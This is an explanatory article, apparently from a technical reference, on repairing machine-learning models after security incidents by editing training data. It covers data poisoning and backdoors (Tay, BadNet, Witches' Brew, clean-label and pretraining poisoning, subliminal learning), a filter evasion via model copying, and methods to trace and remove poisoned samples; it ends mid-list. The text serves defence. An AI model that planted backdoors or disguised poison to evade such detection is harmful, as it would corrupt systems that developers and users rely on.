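# Patching a Machine-Learning Model Through Its Training Data After a Security Incident

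## What a data patch is and which incidents call for one

A data patch is a repair to a machine-learning model made by changing its training data. After a security incident, the developer deletes, corrects or adds training samples and then updates the model to close one known vulnerability. The name comes from software, where a patch is a change to the code, usually small, that removes a known flaw. Developers have reason to consider a data patch when the fault originated in the data, because somebody tampered with it, annotators mislabelled it, it contained material the developer had no right to use, or it lacked examples of a later attack.

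Editing the dataset is usually the easy half of the job. Getting the edit into the model is harder, because of how training works.

### From data to weights

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Training usually begins with random weights. The training program feeds the network a small batch of samples, measures how far its outputs lie from the right answers (the loss), and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight would have to move to increase the loss fastest. It then moves every weight a little the other way and takes the next batch:

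new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

After training, the developer deploys the model's weights. The model does not use the dataset when it answers a question, so deleting a file from the dataset does not change the model. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, write the trained model as M = A(S), where A is the learning algorithm and S is the dataset. If the developer later edits S, M stays the same until someone runs A again or changes M in some other way.

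The developer also cannot simply subtract the steps that one sample caused, because each gradient depends on the weights at that moment, and those weights depend on every earlier batch. Removing a sample from the tenth batch, for example, would have changed all the later steps too.

Systems that use retrieval-augmented generation, which look up documents when a user asks a question, are a partial exception. The operator can delete a poisoned document from the database and rebuild the search index so that the next query no longer retrieves it. This repairs the database without changing the model's weights.

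### Four kinds of incident

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The best-known public case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), Microsoft's engineers trained Tay on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, and designed it to keep learning language from the people who talked to it. Within hours, a post on the message board 4chan urged users to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Many users did so with a "repeat after me" function that made Tay echo whatever they typed. Tay also produced offensive messages that it had not been told to repeat. When one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned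 totalitarianism from Hitler. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 95,000 tweets.

PromptRiskDB, which carries a copy of the attack catalogue MITRE ATLAS, classifies the Tay incident as poisoning, on the grounds that users skewed the bot's dataset and it later repeated their language to innocent people. That seems right for the unprompted remarks, but it fits the echoed tweets less well. Removing the command that made Tay repeat its input would have stopped those tweets, but no change to the training data would have.

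Tay is the standard example of poisoned training data, but the public record does not show that Microsoft responded with a data patch. It took Tay offline, and on 25 March its head of research, Peter Lee, apologised in a blog post (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Five days later Microsoft accidentally switched the bot back on during testing. Tay tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police and sent the same line to hundreds of users before going offline again. NDTV quoted Microsoft as saying that Tay would stay offline during "adjustments" (*Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter*), but the company never publicly relaunched it. Some months later Microsoft released a successor, Zo, with a topic filter that broke off conversations about politics, religion and other contentious subjects.

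Wrong labels are a separate problem, since the sample itself may be good. In a borderline example from 2020, McAfee's researchers noticed an odd rise in reports of one ransomware family. PromptRiskDB recounts that someone had run a single file through "metame", a tool that rewrites program code, and that many of the resulting variants had reached a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. Some of the variants would not run, yet they still counted as part of the ransomware family. A file that cannot run cannot encrypt anything, so the label is at least doubtful, and a malware detector that trains on such labels may learn the wrong features. Someone caused these bad labels on purpose, but bad labels also arise by accident, for instance when annotators misread the guidelines for telling two classes apart.

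A dataset can contain private or unlawful content without making the model inaccurate. In 2023, for example, researchers found links to child sexual abuse material in the image dataset LAION-5B. The harm lies in holding such material and training on it, and in the chance that the model will reproduce it. Goel and colleagues point out that removing accurate but private samples typically makes a model somewhat worse, whereas removing manipulated samples should improve it on the inputs that the manipulation affected.

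In the last kind of incident, the existing training data is sound but incomplete. The security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers exploited such a gap in Proofpoint's email filter (CVE-2019-20634). They collected the machine-learning scores that the filter exposed in email headers, used them to build a copy of the model, and worked out from the copy how to write malicious emails that the real filter would rate favourably. An ordinary code change could hide the scores, but teaching the filter to recognise such emails would take a data patch, because its training data presumably held few or none of them.

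Each of these incidents has an obvious operation. Developers delete poisoned or unlawful samples, correct wrong labels, and add examples where there is a gap. But they can also use a different operation. For example, they can delete a mislabelled photograph instead of relabelling it, or add counterexamples against a backdoor when nobody has found the poisoned samples. The only exception is unlawful material, which they must delete regardless of the effect on accuracy.

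### Counting the bad data and measuring the damage

All training samples that contribute to an incident make up the bad data, whether or not anyone has found them. The flagged data is the part of it that the developer has identified; papers often call it the "forget set" or "deletion set". The identified fraction is

α = number of flagged samples ÷ number of bad samples

and α = 1 means that the developer has found everything. Suppose that 500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned and the developer finds 400 of them. Then α = 0.8, and 100 poisoned images remain in the dataset.

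α is hard to calculate because its denominator includes bad samples that nobody has found. A developer can estimate the denominator by thoroughly checking a random slice of the dataset. If they find 50 bad images in a random tenth of the dataset, the whole set probably contains about 500, and α is about 0.1. Goel and colleagues assume roughly this situation in their experiments, where the flagged data is a random sample of the bad data and so resembles the rest of it. If an investigation begins with a tip-off about one website, the flagged data may not resemble the rest.

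Two measurements describe how well a patch has worked. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs that the incident does not affect. Both are easiest to see with a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Goel and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image classifier by turning 0.3 percent of the pixels white at the bottom right of some training images and relabelling those images as class zero. A model trained on them tends to classify any image with those white pixels as class zero.

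With invented numbers, a test of two possible patches might come out like this:

| Model | Triggered images put in the attacker's class (of 1,000) | Attack success rate | Ordinary images classified correctly (of 10,000) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 950 | 95% | 9,200 | 92% |
| Patch A | 30 | 3% | 9,100 | 91% |
| Patch B | 0 | 0% | 6,000 | 60% |

Patch B has the lower attack success rate and has wrecked the classifier. Patch A's remaining 3 percent may be harmless, because a model that never saw the poison would also put a few images in the attacker's class by mistake, and that model's rate is a fairer target than zero. (Testers should leave out images that truly belong to the attacker's class, or correct answers will count as successful attacks.)

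A model with a low attack success rate can still misclassify triggered images. Under patch A, the model keeps 970 of them out of the attacker's class, but it might put 150 of those in another wrong class. Goel and colleagues therefore measure accuracy on the affected inputs directly and call it corrected accuracy. In this example it would be 82 percent.

### How far the comparison with software holds

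*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists four ways vulnerabilities in machine learning tend to differ from those in ordinary software. Some of the four remain more accurate than others.

Their main claim was that patching is harder. A programmer can often correct a coding mistake with a small local change, but a model has no single line to correct. The available fixes tend to be partial, to lower accuracy (as with image classifiers hardened against deceptive noise) or to cost too much (OpenAI left a known bug in GPT-3 alone rather than pay for retraining). Later work supports this. Goel and colleagues manipulated 1 percent of a training set, then deleted 80 percent of the manipulated samples and retrained from the start, and the harm persisted. Checking a fix is also harder. In its guidance on AI incident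 response, Microsoft notes that the same prompt may produce different output tomorrow, so one passed test is weak evidence that a fix worked, and responders have to keep monitoring after the repair.

The problem gets worse if the next model starts training before anyone finds the cause. A harmless case from 2026 involved OpenAI models that had begun putting goblins and gremlins in their answers. The cause was a faulty reward signal in the training of ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and the new model also mentioned the creatures. This was a fault of style, not a security incident, but a poisoned dataset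 could get into the next model in the same way.

Lohn and Hoffman also expected many systems to remain vulnerable because their vendors could not or would not fix them. One of their reasons, specific to machine learning, is that a defence against one attack can make another easier. For example, a classifier hardened against images that hide a tank may become easier to fool into seeing a tank where there is none. They compared such systems to the old Windows XP machines that left Britain's National Health Service exposed to the WannaCry attack of 2017. Microsoft is more hopeful about fixing vulnerable systems. It treats lists of blocked inputs as a stopgap, since attackers adapt, and regards better classifiers and systemic fixes as the lasting solution. Even so, its responders filter and restrict first and repair later, which is close to what the CSET brief recommended.

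Of the differences Lohn and Hoffman describe, their claim that vulnerabilities can be specific to each user now applies least consistently across systems. They had in mind systems such as face unlocking on a phone, where the model adapts to its owner and one patch may not suit everybody. Customers of a hosted chatbot mostly share one set of weights, which the vendor can replace for all of them at once. The claim still applies to organisations that fine-tune their own copy of a model (train it further on a smaller set of data), because repairing the original does not repair the copies.

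Finally, they judged that published attacks on machine learning were brittle and more useful as warnings than as weapons. This looks like the weakest of the four today. A crowd with no special skill had already manipulated Tay. By June 2026 security teams were investigating prompt-injection attempts (inputs that smuggle in instructions) against Microsoft's Copilot, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*. But those attempts may not have succeeded, and prompt injection works through the model's inputs, so they are poor evidence of how often anyone poisons training data.

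### The data patch within an incident response

The brief anticipated that responsibility for security would move from vendors towards users. But the vendor usually has to make a data patch, because customers rarely have the dataset or the means to repeat the training. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, an open project under the standards body OASIS, makes providers responsible for the robustness of the underlying model and the organisations that use it responsible for prompts, filtering and monitoring.

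The framework separates containment, eradication, and recovery. Containment stops the harm while the cause is still in place. Responders add emergency filters, limit or block access, isolate components, or return to an earlier model. Eradication removes the cause. Recovery brings the service back in phases, under closer monitoring than before. A data patch is part of eradication, and the service depends on containment until the patch is ready. In Microsoft's timetable, containment happens in the first hour, broader mitigation in the first 24 hours, and the fix at the source over days or weeks.

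The Coalition for Secure AI calls for forensic copies, including copies of the model's weights, before containment begins. A developer making a data patch needs the old model to compare the attack success rate before and after the repair.

The Coalition sorts its eradication remedies by level. At the data level, responders remove poisoned data and reconstruct embeddings, the numerical representations that a system uses to search its documents. At the model level, they roll back to a secure version or strengthen guardrails. Prompts and output filters have their own levels. The list omits retraining, which would carry a data-level repair into the model's weights, though the framework calls for it under recovery. A team that followed only the eradication list could clean its dataset and leave the poisoned model running. Rolling back the model avoids this problem if the earlier version predates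 the bad data.

The framework also contains a sample playbook for poisoned training data, in a machine-readable format that security tools can execute. It has four steps:

1. The workflow starts.
2. A script scans the training data for shifts in distribution and for odd labels. The preset threshold above which a data point counts as anomalous is 0.85.
3. An analyst reviews the scores, compares them with known poisoning patterns such as backdoor signatures, and confirms how likely poisoning is.
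4. The workflow ends.

The playbook ends the same way whether or not the analyst has confirmed anything. The Coalition's template calls for containment, eradication and recovery steps in every playbook, but this one, labeled "detection", has none. In its counterpart for tampered agent memory, responders quarantine the session, delete or relabel the bad records, and retrain or reset the agent if the attack has affected its planning. For poisoned training data, the developer has to write the equivalent steps unaided. The scan also provides little information for writing them. Attackers try to make poison inconspicuous, so some of it may score below the threshold, and the analyst has a set of flagged samples but no estimate of α.

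## Finding the training data responsible

An investigator usually starts with one or a few bad outputs and a dataset too large to read. To trace an output back to the data, they can use records of where each sample came from, estimate how much each sample contributed to the output, or search for groups of samples that affect the model in an unusual way. Recall and precision measure how well this worked. Recall is the identified fraction α, and precision is the share of suspected samples that are bad. When precision is low, the developer also throws out good data.

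### Provenance records

A provenance record lists each sample's source, collection date, hash (a short code computed from the file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file) and the training runs that used it. If the March version of a model does not respond to a trigger but the April version does, the main suspects are the samples that only the April run used. If some of their hashes no longer match those taken at collection, somebody has changed the files since. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who breaches a server after the developer has scanned the data for poison but before training begins. A second hash check just before training should expose any changes the attacker made to the files.

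Hashes don't help if the data was already bad when it arrived. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the periodic snapshots that Wikipedia publishes for download. The attacker edits pages shortly before a snapshot, leaving volunteers no time to undo the edits. A provenance record for those pages would show the correct source and date and a matching hash. Insiders, and outsiders who impersonate a trusted name in a dataset repository, can also get past standard data-security practice. Someone may also tamper with the provenance records themselves, which Shan and colleagues regarded as an open problem.

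Records can still help if they lead to an older, clean version of the source. Esfandiari and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether a once-clean source has since been poisoned. They prove that the test does better than guessing however much computing power the attacker has, and in experiments its error rates were close to those of the best existing detectors. If a source has been poisoned, the investigator still has to work out which samples to remove.

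### Influence functions

The direct way to learn whether a sample caused an output is to delete it, retrain and look at the output again. For 50,000 samples that would take 50,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the answer without retraining. They calculate how the loss on a test input would change if training gave one sample, z, slightly more weight:

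influence(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

- θ̂ stands for the trained weights, and L(z, θ̂) is the model's loss on sample z.
- ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of that loss, with one number for each weight. ∇L(z_test, θ̂) is the same thing for the test input.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights move, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.
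- The raised T means that the first gradient is laid on its side, so that the multiplication yields a single number.

The formula follows because training ideally ends where the gradient of the average loss is zero. Giving z an extra weight of ε adds ε∇L(z, θ̂) to that gradient, and the weights have to shift until the total is zero again. Near θ̂, a shift changes the gradient of the average loss by H times the shift. The shift is therefore −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂), and multiplying it by the test gradient gives the change in test loss. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, the weights have to shift further to cancel the added gradient, so z has more influence. Deleting z means setting ε = −1/n, where n is the number of training samples, so the predicted change in test loss is −influence/n.

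Take a model with a single weight θ that outputs θ whatever the input, with loss ½(θ − y)², where y is the right answer. Ninety-nine training samples have y = 2, and one poisoned sample has y = 12. Training settles on the average, θ̂ = 2.1. The gradient is θ − y and the second derivative is 1, so H = 1. For a test input whose right answer is 1:

- test gradient: 2.1 − 1 = 1.1
- gradient of the poisoned sample: 2.1 − 12 = −9.9
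- influence: −1.1 × 1 × (−9.9) = 10.89
- predicted change in test loss after deletion: −10.89 ÷ 100 ≈ −0.109

Retraining without the poisoned sample gives θ = 2 and lowers the test loss from 0.605 to 0.5. This change of −0.105 is close to the estimate. Each clean sample has an influence of only −0.11.

A positive score here means that the sample increases the test loss. Some papers reverse the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that deleting the sample should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. An investigator who confuses the two conventions will delete samples from the wrong end of the ranked list.

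Influence functions can work well on simple models. Koh and Liang took data on about 20,000 diabetic patients and removed 20 children who had not been readmitted to hospital, leaving four children, three of whom had been readmitted. They then trained a logistic regression to predict readmission, and it misjudged many children in the test set. The model's weights did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang measured how much each training patient influenced the prediction for one misjudged child, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as anyone else. The method also helps find wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10 percent of the emails in a spam dataset, then checked emails in order of each one's influence on its own loss. This repaired the dataset with fewer checks than starting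 with the highest losses or picking emails at random.

This calculation is harder for large networks. With a million weights, H has a trillion entries, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of weights. Koh and Liang avoid building H by approximating H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂) once and multiplying the result by each sample's gradient, but this still takes one gradient for every training sample. The formula also assumes that there is only one minimum and that training has reached it, neither of which usually holds for a neural network. On a small image network with 2,616 weights that had not finished training, their predictions still had a correlation of 0.86 with the real changes. Shan and colleagues got worse results on bigger networks. When they used influence functions to trace a simple backdoor in a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, precision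 and recall were both below 69 percent. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million images, they gave up after 15 days of computation on four graphics processors.

They attribute the poor accuracy to the formula scoring images one at a time, when poisoned images work as a group. If 5,000 images carry the same trigger, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing.

### Delta-Influence

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, still compute influence scores, but they look at how the scores change when a test input is altered. They begin with one affected input, such as a photograph with the trigger that the model puts in the attacker's class, and score every training sample against it. They take a high score to mean that the sample supports the prediction. Then they give the photograph a random label, blur, rotate or recolour the image, and compute the scores again. The poisoned samples had high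 scores because they link the trigger to the attacker's label. Breaking that link makes their scores drop, while the scores of clean samples mostly move little or in no consistent direction. A single alteration gives a noisy result, so they use several and suspect a sample only if its score drops past a threshold in nearly all of them.

The researchers poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images in three ways. BadNet adds a small patch to an image and changes its label. The frequency trigger also changes the label but spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. Witches' Brew adds faint changes, leaves the labels correct, and is meant to make the model misclassify one chosen image. The table lists precision, then recall. Its first two methods date from 2018, and EK-FAC is a recent way of approximating ordinary influence scores.

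| Method | Frequency trigger | Witches' Brew | BadNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 1.3% / 88.3% | 1.4% / 96.8% | 3.6% / 88.3% |
| Activation clustering | 2.2% / 99.1% | 2.1% / 93.4% | 2.2% / 94.9% |
| EK-FAC | 2.9% / 100% | 0.8% / 17.4% | 2.8% / 67.1% |
| Delta-Influence | 13.3% / 100% | 3.3% / 19.4% | 17.6% / 99.1% |

When Li and colleagues retrained without the images each method flagged, Delta-Influence brought the attack success rate below 5 percent in all six tests (three attacks on each of two datasets). Activation clustering and EK-FAC each did so in three. Delta-Influence still has poor precision. To catch all 500 images with the frequency trigger, it also discarded about 3,250 clean ones. The classifier's accuracy on clean data barely fell, but it might fall further for a developer with less data. The thresholds also need tuning on validation data, which may be hard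 to do for a new attack.

Starting from more affected test inputs can make the search more precise. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, precision against BadNet rose from 49 percent with one affected test input to 67 percent with five, then barely improved with ten. A known poisoned training sample is a less reliable starting point than an affected test input. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, the search from a poisoned sample found 8.4 percent of the poison, and the attack still worked every time after retraining. The same approach succeeded on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. An investigator who has a poisoned file should therefore still try to find an affected test input.

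Recall did not predict success against Witches' Brew. Delta-Influence found only 19.4 percent of the poison on CIFAR-10, but removing it stopped the attack. When Li and colleagues removed only the other 80.6 percent, the attack still succeeded every time. Apparently only a few of the 500 images made the attack work. In contrast, they had to remove nearly all the poison to get rid of the frequency trigger. How much an incomplete α matters for other attacks is a question about the methods that update the model.

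### Grouping samples

The two methods from 2018 compare the model's internal representations of the training samples in one class, meaning the numbers that its last hidden layer produces for each sample. They do not need an affected test input. With spectral signatures, the developer finds the direction in which the representations vary most and removes the samples that lie furthest along it. With activation clustering, the developer splits the class into two clusters and, if they separate well, treats the smaller one as poison. Both methods work only if the representations of poisoned samples differ from those of clean ones. In tests by Shan and colleagues, spectral signatures reached 43.2 percent precision and 67.4 percent recall on a face recogniser with a backdoor triggered by real eyeglasses. On a malware classifier, precision was 2.1 percent and recall was 15.1 percent.

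Poison Forensics, the method that Shan and colleagues propose, groups samples by their effect on the model's weights and then tests each group against the attack itself:

1. For every training sample, the software computes how the weights of the final layer would have to move for the model to give all classes equal probability on that sample. Samples with similar effects end up close together.
2. A clustering algorithm divides the samples into two groups.
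3. For each group, the software fine-tunes a copy of the model to give equal probabilities on that group and its normal answers on everything else. The copy stands in for a model that never trained on the group.
4. The software runs the attack input through the copy. If the copy is at least as confident in the attacker's label as the original model was, the group did not cause the attack, and the software drops it from the suspects.
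5. The software divides the remaining suspects again and repeats the test until it can drop nothing more. Whatever remains is the suspected poison.

In the test on BadNet and CIFAR-10, the original model's average loss on the attacker's label was 0.09, which corresponds to roughly 91 percent confidence. Removing a clean group lowered the loss to 0.02 (about 98 percent), while removing the poisoned group raised it to 6.91 (about 0.1 percent), a difference large enough to detect easily.

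Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 attack inputs for each. Precision ranged from 98.4 to 99.8 percent and recall from 96.8 to 99.9 percent. A search took from two minutes for 762 face photographs to three and a half hours for 2.6 million, on one graphics processor. The poisoned data that the search missed mostly contributed little to the attack. In the eyeglasses experiment, removing the missed photographs lowered the attack success rate by 0.08 percent, compared with 1.02 percent for the same number of poisoned photographs picked at random.

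These figures are far better than those for Delta-Influence, but the two teams tested under different conditions. For BadNet, Shan and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of CIFAR-10, and Li and colleagues 1 percent. Spectral signatures had 95.3 percent precision in the first setting and 3.6 percent in the second. The teams also used different networks and thresholds, but rare poison makes any search less precise. A method that finds all the poison and wrongly flags 5 percent of the clean images would have 69 percent precision if 5,000 of 50,000 images were poisoned, but only 17 percent if 500 were. The 2022 results are therefore not a good reason to expect 99 percent precision in a real investigation.

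Poison Forensics held up fairly well against attackers who knew how it worked. Moving the poison closer to clean data to hide it mostly weakened the attack. In one face-recognition test, the attack success rate had fallen from 99.5 to 28.3 percent by the time the method's precision dropped to 95.9 percent. The method can also show that an incident was not poisoning. If removing either of the first two groups of training data makes the wrong answer less likely, the software can rule out neither group, and Shan and colleagues attribute the incident to an ordinary mistake or a doctored input. In their tests, the method never misidentified such cases as poisoning.

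They warn of "false flag" attacks, in which somebody crafts an input so that the search points to an innocent supplier. They want a person to confirm the result using provenance records before anyone assigns blame. Another objection, from graduate course slides at Northeastern University, concerns the third step. A network may have a quicker way to learn to output equal probabilities than forgetting what it learned from those samples. If so, the copy is a poor substitute for a model that never saw them. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, have since extended the approach to find malicious clients in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model without sharing their data.

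### Language models

All these experiments used classifiers with at most a few million training samples. A language model may train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) consider influence functions intractable at that scale. Their tool, *OLMoTrace*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), searches the training data for matching text instead. It works on the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

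The search is fast because Ai2 has sorted the whole dataset in advance, roughly as a dictionary sorts words, with an entry for the text starting at every position. OLMoTrace first finds the longest passages of the model's answer that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the passages whose tokens are rarest, about 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, merges overlapping results, and ranks the documents by how many words they share with the whole conversation. The slow part, up to retrieving the documents, takes about four and a half seconds.

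Many of the documents are only loosely relevant. When GPT-4o rated their relevance from 0 to 3, the top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents this process as a way to identify and attribute memorised content. That is reasonable for a long and distinctive passage, such as a leaked letter that the model recites. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an output. Suppose a chatbot recommends a malicious software package. The matching documents may include both the attacker's pages and news reports warning about the package, and deleting the reports could make the model worse. When a passage occurs more than ten times, OLMoTrace picks ten documents at random, so its results can't replace a full list of the bad data.

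Matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match and leaves short fragments that many programs share. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. It did better than that method on seven-token passages because they rarely contained a renamed variable.

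Methods meant to find the training examples that caused a model's output are difficult to check on language models. *TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact, and describes a benchmark for it. Researchers fine-tune a model on a set of abstracts, identify the facts it gets right only after fine-tuning, and score a method by whether it retrieves the abstracts that express those facts. An abstract can express a fact without having taught it to the model, so the benchmark partly rewards matching content rather than finding causes. Deleting the retrieved examples and retraining would test whether they were responsible, but few people can afford to retrain a large language model.

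### Bad data that looks normal

In many investigations, a person looks at the suspect examples and decides which are bad. Clean-label poison defeats this check because the image seems normal and has the right label. Koh and Liang used their own formula to make such poison for a classifier of dogs and fish. They altered training images too slightly for a person to see and retrained only the top layer of the network. For 57 percent of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to flip its answer. Altering ten per test image flipped all but one. The change was much larger in the network's internal representation than in the pixels, so software might have detected what a person could not. Ambiguous photographs worked best as poison. One showed both a dog and a fish, and an investigator could easily mistake it for an innocent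 labelling problem.

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, poses a similar problem for text. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than three-digit numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes picks the cat. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, though with Qwen only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

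Nief and colleagues used 10,000 lists per dataset and asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. They found the effect with more animals, but only under narrow conditions. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Without fine-tuning, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of answers. After fine-tuning on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 20.8 percent at rank 8, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 22.0 percent at rank 256. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

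The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. A student fine-tuned at rank 8 under a prompt calling it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of answers under the same prompt, but in 0.9 percent under Qwen's default prompt. Llama 3.1 did not show the effect. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and a poor channel for passing on behaviour. This is some reassurance for developers who train all their model's weights. The implications for the GPT models are less clear, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

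The number lists never mention wolves, so a text search would find nothing and a reviewer would approve every sample. One possible lead comes from Schrodi and colleagues, whose work Nief and colleagues summarise. Schrodi and colleagues found that the teacher passes on the trait through the tokens where teacher and student would make different predictions, and that masking those tokens during fine-tuning removes the effect. But to find those tokens, an investigator needs the teacher model, and may need a provenance record to identify it.

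## Deleting the data and retraining

The most direct data patch is to delete the flagged samples and train a new model from scratch on the rest. If the developer has found all the bad data (α = 1), none of its effect can remain in the new model, because the new weights start out random and no bad sample contributes a gradient. The developer doesn't need to know what the bad samples did to the old model.

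Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, use retraining to define what it means to remove data from a model. The starting weights are random and so is the order of the batches, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. It would therefore make no sense to demand that a repaired model match, weight for weight, one that never saw the deleted data. They compare the range of models that each procedure could produce:

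distribution of models after removing d = distribution of models trained without d

Retraining meets this standard automatically if the developer keeps the other settings the same, because retraining is the procedure on the right-hand side. The retrained model can still differ from the old one in ways unrelated to d, so testers have to repeat all their ordinary tests as well as the attack.

Bourtoule and colleagues focused on privacy and did not address poisoning, arguing that their guarantee is stricter than a poisoned model needs. But poisoning is harder in one respect, because people who withdraw their personal data identify the records to delete, while an attacker hides the poisoned ones. The guarantee covers only the data the developer deletes, so retraining could fail in the experiments by Goel and colleagues even when 80 percent of the manipulated samples were known.

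### What a full run costs

According to Lohn and Hoffman, OpenAI avoided an estimated $4.6 million retraining run by leaving a known bug in GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020. They took the cost estimate from a blog post by the cloud company Lambda.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes a data-filtering bug that was not a security hole. OpenAI's researchers tried to remove passages from the training data that also appeared in the benchmarks they would use to test the model, but the bug caused them to miss some. They wrote that retraining was not feasible because of the cost, so they estimated how much the remaining overlaps had affected the scores. A significant minority of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, seemed to be in the training data, but their analysis suggested that this had a negligible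 effect on the result.

Measuring and disclosing the problem was reasonable when the harm was a possibly misleading score, which readers can discount once they know about the problem. It would not work for a backdoor, which an attacker can still use after the developer discloses it.

Small models are much cheaper to retrain. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The largest took this much work on Nvidia's H200 processors:

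| Stage | Time | Processors | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 100 billion tokens of web text | 4.5 days | 16 | 1,728 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 7.7 hours | 8 | 62 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 25 minutes | 8 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning on command-line tasks | 9 hours | 4 | 36 |

The amount of retraining therefore depends on where the bad data entered. If it was in the web text, the developer has to repeat all four stages. If it was in the example answers, the developer can keep the pretrained model and repeat only the last three, which takes less than 6 percent of the total.

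Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so it needed about 130 times as much computation as this 4-billion-parameter model. At the same efficiency, 1,600 H200s could retrain GPT-3 in about six days. GPT-3 would no longer be an extreme case, but Hu and colleagues describe frontier models as orders of magnitude larger than theirs, so the problem probably remains for bigger models.

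### Restarting from a checkpoint

During a long training run, developers periodically save copies of the model, called checkpoints. If bad data entered partway through, they can delete the bad samples and resume training from the last checkpoint saved before that point.

To restart training faithfully, a developer usually needs the weights, the optimizer state (running averages of past gradients for each weight) and the position in the step-size schedule. The open Pythia models come with all of this, so Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, could resume training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from batch 71,000 of 143,000. A developer who restarted there would save about half the compute of a full run.

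How much a restart saves depends on when the first bad sample appeared. The saving is large if the sample was in a batch of documents that the developer added in the last month of training. But developers often shuffle their pretraining data. With k bad samples at random positions, the first one comes, on average, after 1/(k + 1) of the run. That is halfway through for one sample, a tenth of the way for nine, and 0.4 percent of the way for 250, where a restart saves almost nothing.

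When restarting from a checkpoint, it is safer to use the provenance records to choose one from before the first bad sample than to pick the latest one that behaves normally when tested with the trigger. Training curves from the study by Souly and colleagues, which Anthropic ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, show that in runs with 500 poisoned documents, the trigger had almost no effect during the first 20 to 25 percent of training. By the end of that period, the models had already seen 100 to 125 of the documents. A checkpoint from that period would pass the test, but any poison still in the dataset might then add to what the model had already learned. The study did not test such a restart.

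### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues propose a way to prepare for deletions before training starts. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. The developer divides the dataset into shards, for example 20, with each sample in exactly one shard.
2. They train a separate model on each shard.
3. Within a shard, they add the data in slices and save the model before each new slice.
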